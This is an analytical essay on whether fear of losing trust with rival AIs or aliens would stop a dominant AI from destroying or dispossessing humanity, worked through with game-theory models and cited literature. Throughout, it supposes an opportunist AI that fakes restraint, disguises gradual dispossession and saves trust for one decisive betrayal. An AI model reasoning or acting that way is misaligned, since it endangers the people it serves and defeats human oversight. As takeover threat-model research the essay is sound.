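# Reputational costs of conquest for a dominant AI's later bargaining

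## The argument that conquest would cost a dominant AI trust

The reputational argument about AI takeover holds that an AI strong enough to destroy humanity, or to take everything humans own, might refrain because other powerful agents would trust it less afterwards. Those agents could be rival AI systems on Earth, later AIs that it builds or turns into, or civilizations elsewhere. The argument applies even to an AI that doesn't like humans, as long as it expects to achieve more of its own goals if others will make deals with it.

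A *dominant AI* is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that could defeat humanity at little risk to itself. *Conquest* means destroying humans or forcibly taking what they hold. A *counterpart* is an agent strong enough that the dominant AI would later gain by making a deal with it, and the *audience* is the counterparts who might learn how the AI treated humans. An agent's *reputation* is what counterparts believe it will do, based on what it has done.

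The argument is tested when conditions favor conquest, so that the AI can win with little loss and has no use for human workers because its own machines do every job at lower cost. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) write that winning this way would take weapons that cost almost nothing to build, kill people but leave the world's resources intact, and act before humans can respond, even by wrecking their own property out of spite.

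### Why trade and tribute stop protecting humans

Salib and Goldstein hope that trade can keep the peace. They argue that if the law let AIs sign contracts, own property and sue for injuries, humans and AIs could exchange goods and services indefinitely, and the many small gains would add up to more than the gain from a single attack. In their illustrative figures, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and each honoured exchange is worth 3, so trade is worth more after 1,667 exchanges (they leave out discounting). The argument depends on both sides continuing to gain from each exchange. Comparative advantage might let humans keep gaining from trade even with an AI that outperforms them at every task, because the AI could hire them for minor jobs and spend its scarcest resource on major ones. But humans may also consume that resource. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the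 power supply than to feed a workforce, and Salib and Goldstein accept that once humans have nothing to offer, the AI's best strategy is again to take what they have.

The other half of their case for peace is that war destroys resources, and this no longer holds if the AI can win with little destruction. In one of their examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would accept a peaceful split that gives them a little more. But if the AI is almost certain to win and the war would destroy almost nothing, the AI expects nearly everything from fighting, and humans cannot offer it a better deal.

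The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, starts from a worse position, in which humans cannot punish the AI or escape it, and still finds a reason for moderation. He takes it from theories of autocracy: a ruler who expects to stay will tax his subjects instead of plundering them, because plundered people stop producing. Let S be what the AI gets from plundering everything now, s the little it can take in each later period from people who have given up producing, and T the tax it could collect every period if it left them enough to carry on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period's income relative to this one's. It taxes when

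δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.78, and Thompson thinks a machine with no natural lifespan would probably be that patient. If the AI has no use for anything humans produce but still wants their land and energy, T and s both fall to zero while S stays at 100. The condition then becomes δ × 100 ≥ 100, which no δ below 1 can meet, so the AI would not choose to tax however patient it was.

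Thompson's two other safeguards fail for the same reason. In one, humans flee to a rival AI that takes less from them; in the other, they refuse to produce until the AI pays in advance. Both withhold output, which does not deter an AI that has no use for it. In his conclusion, Thompson does consider a self-sufficient AI, and suggests that humans might bribe it to limit the damage it does. But the AI he describes there has no interest in what humans hold. A dominant AI that wants their land could seize both the land and whatever they offer as a bribe.

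### What trust is worth to an agent with deals ahead of it

A small purchase illustrates why the AI might care what third parties think. A buyer pays today for goods that a seller will ship next month. In the payoffs Salib and Goldstein assign to this kind of sale, each side gets 1 if there is no deal and 3 if both perform, while a party that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Once the money has arrived, the seller does better by keeping the goods as well. The buyer foresees this and never pays. Both sides wanted the deal and neither attacked the other, but each ends up with 1 instead of 3. Economists and political scientists call this a *commitment problem* because one party cannot assure the other that it will keep its part later.

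Courts can enforce an ordinary sale because the buyer can sue, but they could not enforce a pact between humanity and an AI not to attack each other. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI that broke such a pact and won would leave no functioning court to hear the case and perhaps no human to bring it. A dominant AI would face the same problem in its dealings with equals. If it and another power agreed to divide territory, or to pool computing capacity for a century, no third party could hold either one to the agreement.

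So the counterpart has to judge what sort of agent it faces. Game theorists call this hidden disposition the agent's *type*, and two types are enough here. A *promise-keeper* keeps its deals with counterparts even when it could profit by breaking them, while an *opportunist* breaks them whenever it would profit. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller is a promise-keeper with probability p. If the buyer pays first, it gets 3 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages 3p. If it stays at home, it gets 1 for certain. The buyer therefore pays only if p is above one third.

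A seller whose record lowers the buyer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore loses the whole deal and gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. It loses another 2 with every later buyer who has heard the same story. Cheating once brings in 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, so two lost deals are enough to make the theft a mistake, provided that the seller does not discount the future heavily. The argument does not require a well-meaning AI, because an opportunist can do this calculation as well as a promise-keeper can. This is also a weakness, because a buyer learns little from good conduct that an opportunist would copy.

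An important difference between conquest and cheating a customer is that conquest would injure humans, while the AI's later bargaining partners would be someone else. The reputational argument therefore depends on those outsiders inferring how the AI would treat them from how it treated humans. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that small repeated contracts can build reputation, but in that case the AI would be earning the trust of the people it trades with.

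### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument needs all of the following.

1. The AI will meet counterparts.
2. They will learn how it treated humans.
3. They will infer from this how it would treat them.
4. Their distrust will cost it deals, and no cheaper way of earning trust will repair the loss.
5. The expected loss exceeds what conquest gains.

The first four premises do not have to be certain. Write p for the probability that all four hold, L for the value of the deals that the AI would then lose, and G for how much more it would gain from conquest than from leaving humans alone. The AI holds back if p × L is greater than G. A chance of one in a thousand is enough if the lost deals are worth more than a thousand times the gain from conquest. But if the AI is sure that one of the premises is false, for example because it is sure that it will never meet anyone, then p is zero and the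 size of L is irrelevant.

Writers on AI safety have made several versions of this argument. Some write open letters to a future superintelligence, hoping the text will end up in AI training data. They describe seizing human possessions as a breach of property rights that other AIs would notice, and the survival of humans as a sign that the AI is safe to deal with. Others write for human readers about AIs that expect to encounter alien civilizations, which would see the survival of an AI's creators as evidence of its restraint. Assadi argues from property rights that AIs with holdings of their own have reason to object when one of them takes from humans.

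Premise 3 is the first one many readers will doubt. An AI could conquer humanity without breaking any promise, and humans were never its equals. A bank does not usually turn down a farmer for a loan because he drained a marsh. Defenders of the premise have to explain how humans differ from the marsh, and they can point out that humans own property, make agreements and, in this scenario, built the AI. It is much less clear that these differences would matter to a counterpart with wholly alien goals, which might look only at how the AI treats agents who can hurt it.

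The main critics of the argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object most strongly to the second half of premise 4. They suggest that two AIs might not have to infer each other's intentions from past conduct. One could examine the other's mind, each could rebuild itself to make its reliability obvious, or the two could supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted to act for them. If such methods work and require less sacrifice than sparing humanity, a conqueror can regain trust after the conquest, and people could remain unprotected even if the first three premises are all true.

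### Destruction, dispossession and the other reasons to hold back

Conquest could mean *destruction*, which kills humans, or *dispossession*, which takes their property and power but leaves them alive. A counterpart might judge the two very differently. Dispossession would give the AI most of what it could want from humans, including land, energy, raw materials, and control over what happens next. Killing them as well would free up the food and space they would still use and remove the need to guard them.

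Sparing humans may be considerable trouble for the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that killing humans looks much easier than building surveillance that could stop them from making a competing superintelligence even as they try to subvert it. A reader replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Both are judgments without data behind them. Still, the essay identifies a factor that matters here, the difficulty of guarding humans. An AI that can guard them easily gives up little by sparing their lives, but returning their property would mean giving up everything it took.

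The reputational argument could succeed against killing humans and fail against taking their property. A modest fear of distrust might outweigh the small extra gain from killing them but not the much larger gain from dispossessing them. The bare survival of humans might satisfy later counterparts who feared annihilation, but it would not reassure those worried about their own holdings, who would look at what became of human property. An AI that later regretted its conquest could also return property more easily than it could restore the dead.

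Reputation is also only one of several reasons why humans might survive, and it is easy to confuse with the others, the most obvious of which is kindness. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum essay, describes a future in which AIs give human welfare at least slight weight, and humans live on with a tiny portion of the resources they might have had across the universe. Such an AI would spare humans even if nobody else ever found out. An AI moved by reputation alone would lose its reason to spare them once it was confident that it could hide or fake what had happened. An AI that needed human labor would also have a reason to spare humans without being observed, but it would lose that reason when machines could do the work.

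Fear of retaliation is harder to separate from reputation, because it also involves outsiders who learn what the AI did. A power that punishes conquerors on principle attacks the AI or withholds goods because of its past, and may do so even while fully trusting it to keep a bargain. A counterpart that acts on reputation has no interest in avenging humans and refuses a deal because it expects the AI to cheat. Evidence of good faith would make that counterpart willing to deal again, but it might not deter a power that wants to punish the AI.

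Rewards can be independent of reputation in the same way. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans send a message into space asking its recipients to favor any AI that has treated its creators well, and promising to do the same for AIs that the recipients create. If aliens adopted this rule, an AI would have a practical reason to preserve humanity even if its treatment of humans did not predict how it would treat aliens, so the argument would not need premise 3. It would instead need aliens to receive the message and choose to follow it, and the AI to think this likely enough to justify preserving humanity.

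## How reputation restrains a strong player, and when it stops

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever breaking it pays. The Foole asks why it would be unreasonable for a man to take a kingdom by unjust violence if nothing could hurt him for it. Hobbes replies in chapter 15 that where there is no common government, nobody is strong enough to survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenants and thinks it reasonable to do so can join a confederacy and remain in it only as long as its members misjudge him. They may do so, but he can't reasonably count on it. Hobbes adds that a man who wins a throne by rebellion had no good reason to expect success, and that by his example "others are taught to gain the same in like manner."

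Part of this reply does not apply to a dominant AI. It needs no allies against humans, so exclusion from a confederacy hurts it only if it will later meet counterparts. The example it sets endangers it only if someone who could follow that example remains, such as a rival AI or a successor agent. Hobbes also holds that an act is unjust only if it breaks a covenant, so an AI that had promised humans nothing could conquer them without breaking one.

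### How patient the AI would have to be

Hobbes does not say how large a prize would make the risk worth taking. Suppose that honest dealing earns an agent 1 in every round, while cheating earns 5 once and nothing afterwards, because nobody will deal with a cheat. With δ again as the weight on the next round's income, honest dealing for as long as the game lasts is worth

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

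Honesty is worthwhile when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 5, so δ must be at least 0.8. If the one-off prize is 1,000, δ must be at least 0.999.

The number δ combines patience with the chance that dealings continue. A very patient AI might value next round's income at 0.9995 of this round's but think that each round has a 1% chance of being the last. Its δ is then 0.9995 × 0.99, or about 0.9895, and a future of honest dealing is worth about 95 to it, roughly a tenth of the prize of 1,000. Even an AI that did not discount future income at all would have to expect a thousand rounds on average for honesty to be worth as much as the prize. So a machine's long life, which Thompson took as a reason for patience, is not enough by itself, because the machine must also expect to keep finding partners.

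An AI's incentive to protect its reputation also depends on how often it makes deals. If it discounts by 0.1% a year and makes one deal a year, its discount factor between deals, δ, is 0.999. If it makes one deal a century, δ falls to about 0.905, and its future deals are together worth only about ten times as much as a single deal. Great powers that rarely meet could still have reason to be honest, but each meeting would have to be very valuable.

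The calculation also favors honesty by assuming that the cheat never makes another deal. If counterparts forget or forgive, an agent that doesn't discount the future at all would have to be refused for at least 999 rounds before the prize of 1,000 stopped being worth taking.

### Why a known ending should destroy reputation, and why it may not

So far the agent has never known for certain which round would be its last. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten asked what happens when everyone knows the last round. In his example, a chain store operates in a fixed number of towns. In each town, one rival sees what happened in the earlier towns and then decides whether to open a shop. If the rival enters, the store can share the market or fight with ruinously low prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, state the payoffs in general form, and the figures here are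 one case that fits their conditions.

| What happens in a town | Rival gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, store fights | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten off, so it will share, and the last rival enters whatever happened earlier. In the town before that, fighting can't change what the last rival does, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters, the store never fights, and its reputation deters no one. This conflicts with the common-sense view that the store should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Economists call it the *chain-store paradox* because the logic seems sound but few people believe the result.

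Kreps and Wilson resolve it by assuming that rivals see a small probability p that the store is of a type that gains by fighting. That type always fights, so if the store shares even once, rivals know it is the ordinary type, and every later rival enters. An ordinary store therefore fights early on to pass for the other type. A rival stays out if p is greater than (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, counting its own. If p is one in a thousand, rivals stay out as long as at least ten towns remain.

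Near the end, the bluff no longer reliably deters rivals. Suppose p is 1/10 and three towns remain. The rival enters, and in equilibrium an ordinary store fights with probability 1/3. Since a store that likes fighting always fights, the rival expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and its expected gain from entering is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the store does fight, the next rival raises its estimate of p from 1/10 to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, and is then indifferent between entering and staying out. In the last town, an ordinary store always shares.

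The mathematics of the chain store, which wants to look dangerous, also applies to an AI that wants to look reliable so that it can make deals. In the sale from the previous section, a buyer pays only if the probability of delivery is above one in three. If each buyer in a fixed series can see every earlier sale, an opportunist delivers at first for the same reason that the ordinary store fights. In that series, a buyer with n sales to go pays if the probability that the seller is a promise-keeper is above (1/3)ⁿ. If that probability is one in a thousand, buyers pay as long as seven or more sales remain.

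But this makes it uncertain whether conquest would harm an AI's reputation at all. A counterpart deciding whether to attack the AI will care how it fights, so a record of conquest could deter an attack. A counterpart deciding whether to hand over something valuable in advance will care whether the AI is reliable. The reputational argument therefore requires later meetings to be mostly about trust, since conquest could improve the AI's position if they are mostly about whether to attack it.

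### How much doubt is enough, and who has to be watching

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), published alongside Kreps and Wilson's paper, introduces the doubt differently. In its model, the store always loses money by fighting, but rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as fighting everyone. Suppose every rival could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would by entering unopposed. If rivals put the chance of such a rule at one in a thousand, at most four of them will ever enter against a store that always fights, however many towns there are. If they put it at one in a billion, the limit is fourteen.

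A store can deter a rival that has no doubts about it. In one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, the first rival knows that the store loses by fighting it, and the store knows that this rival knows. The store is unsure only about what the next rival knows. Fighting costs the store 0.2 and has an even chance of scaring off the next rival, which would be worth 1, so fighting gains it 0.3 on average. The first rival sees this and stays out. Selten's reasoning requires *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows the facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. An AI could likewise care about its reputation with counterparts who already know it is an opportunist, as long as it thinks that others might not know.

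Milgrom and Roberts expect reputations to form when people are unsure of one another's options or motives and either deal together repeatedly in related circumstances or can see one another's dealings with others. An AI that conquered humans could gain a reputation with later counterparts only if they could see its dealings with others, since they were not there for the conquest. The circumstances also have to be related. A rival can reasonably expect a chain store to behave the same way in two towns because the towns are much alike. A war against humans and a treaty between equals are much less alike, and the next section considers what an observer could infer from one about the other.

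In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine set a lower bound on how much a patient agent could gain from its reputation. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) illustrates the bound with a small game that can be read as a game of trust. One long-lived player faces a series of observers, who each play once. The player chooses whether to be honest or cheat, and each observer chooses whether to trust it. If the observer trusts it, the player gets 2 for honesty and 3 for cheating. If the observer doesn't, it gets 0 for honesty and 1 for cheating. An observer does best to trust the player if honesty is more likely than not. In a single round, the player cheats, the observer expects this and doesn't trust it, and the player gets 1. It would get 2 if it could publicly commit to honesty.

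Now say observers think there is one chance in a thousand that the player is always honest. An observer withholds trust only if they put the chance of honesty in that round at one half or less. If the player is then honest, the next observer must at least double the probability that it is always honest. Nine doublings raise one in a thousand above one half, so a player who is honest every time meets distrust in at most nine rounds. An opportunist can secure the same result by being honest every time. Its average payoff per round is then at least 2 × 0.99⁹, or about 1.83, with a δ of 0.99, and at least 1.98 with a δ of 0.999. This bound approaches 2 as the player becomes more patient, and it holds in every equilibrium of the game.

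This strongly supports the idea that an opportunist would invest in a good reputation, but the conditions are demanding. Each observer must see the whole record, play only once, and have no reputation of its own to protect. Honesty must also be visible even when the observer has refused to trust. The sale doesn't meet this last condition, because a buyer who doesn't buy never learns whether the seller would have shipped. An AI with a bad reputation might therefore find it very hard to recover, because nobody would give it a deal in which it could prove itself. If conquest did give it a bad reputation, that reputation could last longer than the bound suggests.

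Powerful counterparts would also have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson examine what happens when a store and a single rival meet repeatedly and each is unsure whether the other is tough. Both keep fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give in first. When only one side expects many further rounds, the other has little reason to fight this way. Two dominant AIs would be closer to the store and the persistent rival, and each might take heavy losses to build its reputation without gaining the advantage a patient player can get against a series of short-term opponents.

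A more basic difficulty is that these models don't determine whether others will respond to a player's past conduct. In an appendix, Milgrom and Roberts let the store face an endless series of rivals who all know its payoffs. If the store is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which rivals stay out for fear of a fight, another in which they ignore the past and always enter, and uncountably many in between. The condition on δ has the same limitation, because it establishes when honesty can be worthwhile if others respond to dishonesty, but not whether they will. A society of AIs could be stable whether everyone shunned conquerors or nobody cared about past conquests.

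Small doubts about a player's type can narrow these possibilities, but the modeler has to choose which doubts to assume. Kreps and Wilson suspect, without offering proof, that a clever choice could produce almost any result, and they add that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." For example, conquest will alarm observers if they think AIs either spare the weak and keep their word or do neither. It may not alarm them if they think an AI is likely to crush the weak but deal honestly with equals.

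### Supremacy as the last round

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans should not expect a superintelligence to honor a bargain it made when it was weaker. They base this on the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. When the players meet repeatedly, Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, does well. But if both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, neither can be punished for betraying the other in the tenth.

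The usual reply is that people seldom know which meeting is the last. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that sometimes they do, as when one party becomes so strong that the other has no realistic chance of retaliating. They cite the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans. A dominant AI would have this advantage over humans, and it could choose which meeting was the last. Humans would find it hard to judge its intentions from its earlier good conduct, since an opportunist that still needed them would have behaved just as well.

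The AI may still deal with other powers after its last round with humans. According to the essay, the Europeans may have expected some damage to their reputation, but this did not stop them. The last-round problem applies in full only if the AI has no prospect of meeting other counterparts after the conquest. Otherwise, the number of future deals matters. In the series of sales described above, an AI with two deals ahead of it can win the next buyer's trust only if that buyer already puts the chance that it is a promise-keeper above one in nine. With seven deals ahead, the threshold falls to one in 2,187. An AI that expected to meet only a couple of other powers would therefore have a much weaker reason to protect its reputation than one that expected to meet many.

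### Saving up trust for one large betrayal

An agent with a long record of honesty can still profit from a single betrayal. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through its actions. The agent benefits from building trust, and Sobel describes when it then benefits from exploiting that trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how secret sources of intelligence are managed over time, say that early trust-building "typically precedes exploitation" in models of this kind.

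If δ is 0.99 and honest dealing is worth 1 a round, the trust an agent keeps by being honest today brings it δ/(1 − δ), or 99, in later rounds. Today's honest income adds 1, so the agent should cheat only for a prize above 100. It will refuse a prize of 5 in each of two hundred rounds, then accept one of 1,000 in the next. Because the two hundred refusals were in its own interest, they are very weak evidence of what it does when the prize is ten times what its future is worth.

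Conquest is an obvious candidate for the large stake. It would give the AI everything humans hold in one move, and the AI would have no further use for the human trust it lost. It has not yet built any trust with counterparts it has not met, but it would lose the chance to start with a clean record with them, and it has to weigh that loss against what it would gain from conquest.

The AI would also have to keep making this comparison. Suppose it spares humans only because the deals it hopes for are worth more to it than human land. If the land becomes more valuable, or the AI concludes that fewer counterparts exist than it thought, it may decide to take the land. For humans to keep their land for centuries, the AI would have to decide in their favor every time it reconsidered.

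Counterparts could respond by dealing in instalments. If an AI with a δ of 0.99 is to hand over territory in exchange for computing capacity, the two sides can divide the exchange so that neither can ever gain more than 100 by cheating. An opportunist will then perform as reliably as a promise-keeper, and the counterpart has little reason to care what happened to humans. This weakens the reputational argument, because instalments are an easy substitute for trust. They don't work for every deal, however. A power that disarms, or gives another access to its defenses, may not survive the first betrayal, so it has to judge the other party's character beforehand.

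### When observers see only part of what happens

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees exactly what the strong player did. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when observation is noisy, a player can't permanently maintain a reputation for conduct that goes against its interest in a single round. Observers eventually learn what type of player they are facing.

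Suppose, for example, that an honest deal turns out well 90% of the time and a dishonest one still looks fine half the time. Buyers are 99% sure that the seller is a promise-keeper, and they assume that an opportunist would always cheat. One bad result lowers their confidence only to about 95%, because honest deals sometimes go wrong too, so they keep buying. An opportunist with this reputation can therefore cheat once and lose almost nothing, and it then has the same reason to cheat again. If it cheats every time, the odds buyers give to its being a promise-keeper shrink by about two fifths per deal on average, falling from 99 to 1 to even after about nine deals.

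If observers see everything, the temptation to cheat is much weaker, because the first lapse exposes the player. Fear of exposure can keep it honest indefinitely. Cripps and colleagues explain that their theorem is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which was extended to noisy observation in 1992. A sufficiently patient player can get most of the value of a good reputation early in the game, even though much later observers will still find out what kind of player it is.

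Killing everyone on Earth is too large an act to pass for bad luck. A counterpart that could see it at all would probably see it clearly, though it might be unsure whether the AI was to blame or humans had wiped themselves out in a war or with an engineered disease. Dispossession could be much harder to recognize. If an AI bought land, called in debts and rewrote regulations over two hundred years, observers would see a long series of events, each with an innocent explanation. Noise therefore weakens reputation's protection of human property more than its protection of human lives.

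The theorem also assumes that the player's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations should include a way to renew uncertainty about types, and they point to work in which a player's type changes at random. Such a model would suit AIs that modify themselves or build successor agents. The possibility of change gives a reliable AI a reason to keep proving itself, but it also makes a conqueror's record matter less over time. If observers think that an AI has a 1% chance each year of becoming a different sort of agent, the chance that it is unchanged after 500 years is below 1%. A counterpart that first met the AI then could reasonably ignore what it had done to humans, unless it had done something similar since.

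### Punishment without the victim

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, punishment comes from the player who was cheated. Tit for Tat works because that player can retaliate in the next round. Humans who have been killed or have lost everything to a dominant AI cannot retaliate by refusing it a deal. Any punishment has to come from third parties, as it does in Hobbes's confederacy, and they need to know what the AI did and have a motive to punish it.

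The AI's later bargaining partners need to know that humans existed and what became of them. They also need to know that the AI they are dealing with did it, or that it descends from the agent that did and still has the same disposition. If they care about broken promises, as Hobbes did, they need to know whether the AI had made any. A ruined planet would show that something had gone badly wrong, but it might reveal none of this.

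The simplest motive for refusing a distrusted seller is self-protection. The buyer refuses for its own sake, so no one has to organize or fund the refusal. But in the sale described earlier, the buyer refuses only if it puts the chance that the seller will deliver below one in three. If its estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, it still expects 1.2 from the deal, against 1 from staying at home, so it goes ahead and the AI loses nothing from its conquest. If the estimate falls to 0.2, the buyer expects only 0.6 and refuses. Even then, the AI may be able to save the deal by paying the buyer 0.4 in advance, which brings the buyer's expected return back up to 1. A distrusted seller who delivers then earns 2.6 instead of 3, a loss of 0.4, compared with a loss of 2 if the deal fell through. This calculation assumes that one side can pay the other in something both value, and such a payment would not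 help where a betrayal could destroy the buyer.

Punishing a conqueror that one still trusts is harder. A buyer with an estimate of 0.5 gives up 0.5 by staying away, and it bears that loss alone, while any benefit from discouraging conquest goes to everyone, so each counterpart would prefer that the others do the shunning. The conqueror can also break a boycott by offering one member better terms, unless the rest are willing to shun that member too. An established confederacy could enforce a boycott more easily than scattered powers who rarely meet, because it could make shunning a condition of membership.

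Such punishment also comes too late for the victims if the counterpart first learns of humans after they are dead, since refusing to deal with the AI cannot save them. The counterpart then gains from punishing the AI only if another potential conqueror is watching and might otherwise attack the counterpart or someone it wants to protect.

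## What destroying or sparing humans would tell an observer

A counterpart that protects itself by turning down a deal must believe that an AI's treatment of humans helps to predict how it would treat a counterpart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, shows when that belief is reasonable by comparing how often each type of agent would have treated humans as this AI did.

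Suppose an observer thinks that 30% of AIs are promise-keepers and the rest are opportunists. It also thinks that 10% of promise-keepers and 90% of opportunists would conquer their makers if they safely could. After a conquest, the probability that the conqueror is a promise-keeper is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.66,

or about 4.5%. The same sum is easier to picture with 1,000 AIs. The conquerors among them are 30 promise-keepers and 630 opportunists. The other 340 spare their makers, and 270 of those are promise-keepers, so sparing raises the observer's belief from 30% to about 79%.

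Suppose instead that 80% of promise-keepers would also take from the powerless, although they would never cheat an equal. The conquerors are then 240 promise-keepers and 630 opportunists, so conquest lowers the observer's estimate that the AI is a promise-keeper only to about 28%. Of the 130 AIs that spare their makers, 60 are promise-keepers, so sparing raises the estimate to about 46%.

Conquering humans damages trust only if agents who are reliable toward equals seldom do it. Critics of the reputational argument expect AIs to class humans with livestock. If they do, most AIs that keep promises to equals would conquer humans too, so conquest would be weak evidence of unreliability. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* reports a similar pattern among game show contestants. Opponents cooperated less with contestants who lied by exaggerating the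 money they held. Falsely denying that they held harmful "killer" balls did not reduce cooperation, perhaps because opponents thought anyone with a bad hand would do the same.

Whether a change in belief matters also depends on the observer's initial belief. The buyer in the earlier sale pays only if it puts the chance of delivery above one in three. A buyer that starts at 30% already refuses to buy from strangers, so conquest wouldn't lose the AI a sale, while sparing humans would win it one under either set of assumptions. A buyer that starts at 60% would buy from a stranger, but conquest would lower its belief to about 14% if promise-keepers rarely conquer, which would end the deal. If most promise-keepers do conquer, its belief would fall only to about 57%, still enough for a sale.

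### When restraint is too cheap to be informative

An opportunist that understands this may spare humans to look like a promise-keeper. If 90% of opportunists and 90% of promise-keepers spare humans, the observer's belief stays at 30%. Game theorists say that types *pool* when they behave alike and *separate* when their behavior reveals their type.

Pooling does not necessarily make conquest safe, however. If 99% of promise-keepers spare humans and 90% of opportunists copy them, sparing humans raises the observer's belief that the AI is a promise-keeper only from 30% to 32%, but conquest lowers it to about 4%. The reputational argument needs a large gap between what observers believe after conquest and what they believe after restraint, and that gap can exist even if restraint barely raises their trust. It still requires that promise-keepers almost never conquer. If every AI of both types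 spared humans, Bayes' rule could not determine what to believe about a conqueror, because the observer had assigned conquest a probability of zero. Observers could then assume the worst about any conqueror, and their suspicion could itself keep opportunists from attacking.

An AI that wants sparing humans to count in its favor needs it to be a *costly signal*, an act that other types would lose too much by copying. A high cost alone does not achieve this, because if both types face the same cost, there is no level at which only promise-keepers would spare humans. In the sale, trust raises a promise-keeper's income from 1 to 3 and an opportunist's from 1 to 5, so a promise-keeper will give up at most 2 to look reliable, while an opportunist will give up as much as 4. If sparing humans costs 1, both will do it. If it costs 3, only opportunists will, and if it costs 5, neither will.

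An observer can tell promise-keepers from opportunists if promise-keepers lose less by sparing humans, for example because they place some value on human lives or on leaving other agents alone. If opportunists lose 5 by sparing humans and promise-keepers lose 1, only promise-keepers spare them. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, model a case of this sort, in which help that requires sacrifice reliably shows how much the helper has at stake in the recipient's welfare. In their model, though, the recipient decides whether to trust the helper. A third power that saw an AI protect humans might conclude that the AI values humans and still know little about what it would do to anyone else.

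Future income can also separate types. With ten sales ahead, trust is worth 20 to a promise-keeper. An impatient opportunist cheats the first buyer, makes 4 and loses the rest, so it won't give up 10 to look reliable by sparing humans. A patient opportunist will, because it can deliver nine times and cheat only the last buyer. Sparing humans is then evidence of patience, and the observer remains unsure what the AI would do in a final deal.

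An AI could show patience without being kind. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, observers infer trustworthiness from how much an agent sacrifices. The conditions for trust don't depend on how much the act benefits others, so even an act that benefits nobody can meet them. An AI could then prove as much by destroying valuable equipment as by leaving humans equally valuable land. Sparing humans is a better signal only if observers care about how the AI uses power over others as well as how much it can bear to lose.

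Once the AI controls the resources of a galaxy, it could leave humans the Earth by giving up less than a billionth of what it owns. Any opportunist could easily do the same, so this would be weak evidence that the AI can be trusted. Leaving humans a tenth of the galaxy would be much more convincing, but the AI would be giving up that much for trust it might never use. The best time to send a convincing signal without giving up so much may be early, when the AI is still confined to one solar system and Earth's materials make up a noticeable share of what it could have. An observer would then need to know what the AI owned when it decided, and be able to tell real restraint from faked evidence.

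### Whether generosity to the powerless predicts reliability

Experiments with people give some support to inferring how someone will treat one victim from how they treated another. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had 215 Oxford students divide £8 with someone who had no say. A student could keep £7 and give £1, or keep £4.50 and give £3.50. Each then played a trust game with a different person, who could hand over money in the hope of getting a share back. If that person did, the student could keep £10 and leave them £1, or keep £6 and leave them £5.

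Of the students who had been generous, 80% went on to return money to the person who trusted them, compared with 28% of the others. Treating a powerless stranger well thus predicted treating a third party well, and the reputational argument depends on this kind of inference.

Applying Bayes' rule to these numbers gives less reason to expect that conquest would be punished. About 40% of the students proved trustworthy. Learning that a student had been generous would raise an observer's estimate from 40% to 80%, while learning that a student had been mean would lower it only to 28%. The drop is small because more than half of the trustworthy students had also taken the larger share from someone who couldn't object. But keeping £7 is a far milder act than conquest, and trustworthy people might abstain from conquest much more consistently.

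The students' motives for being generous also mattered. In three versions of the experiment, they divided the £8 without knowing that a trust game would follow. In the fourth, they knew about the game and knew they could reveal their choice to the other player. This gave cheats more reason than honest students to feign generosity. Generosity cost £2.50, while being trusted was worth £8 to a student who meant to keep the money and £4 to one who meant to return it. Generosity for show was therefore worthwhile for a cheat if it brought at least a 31% chance of being trusted, while an honest student needed at least 63%. In the fourth version, 11% of students were generous and then kept the money, compared with 3% in the others. Generosity was also a somewhat weaker guide to trustworthiness in that version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

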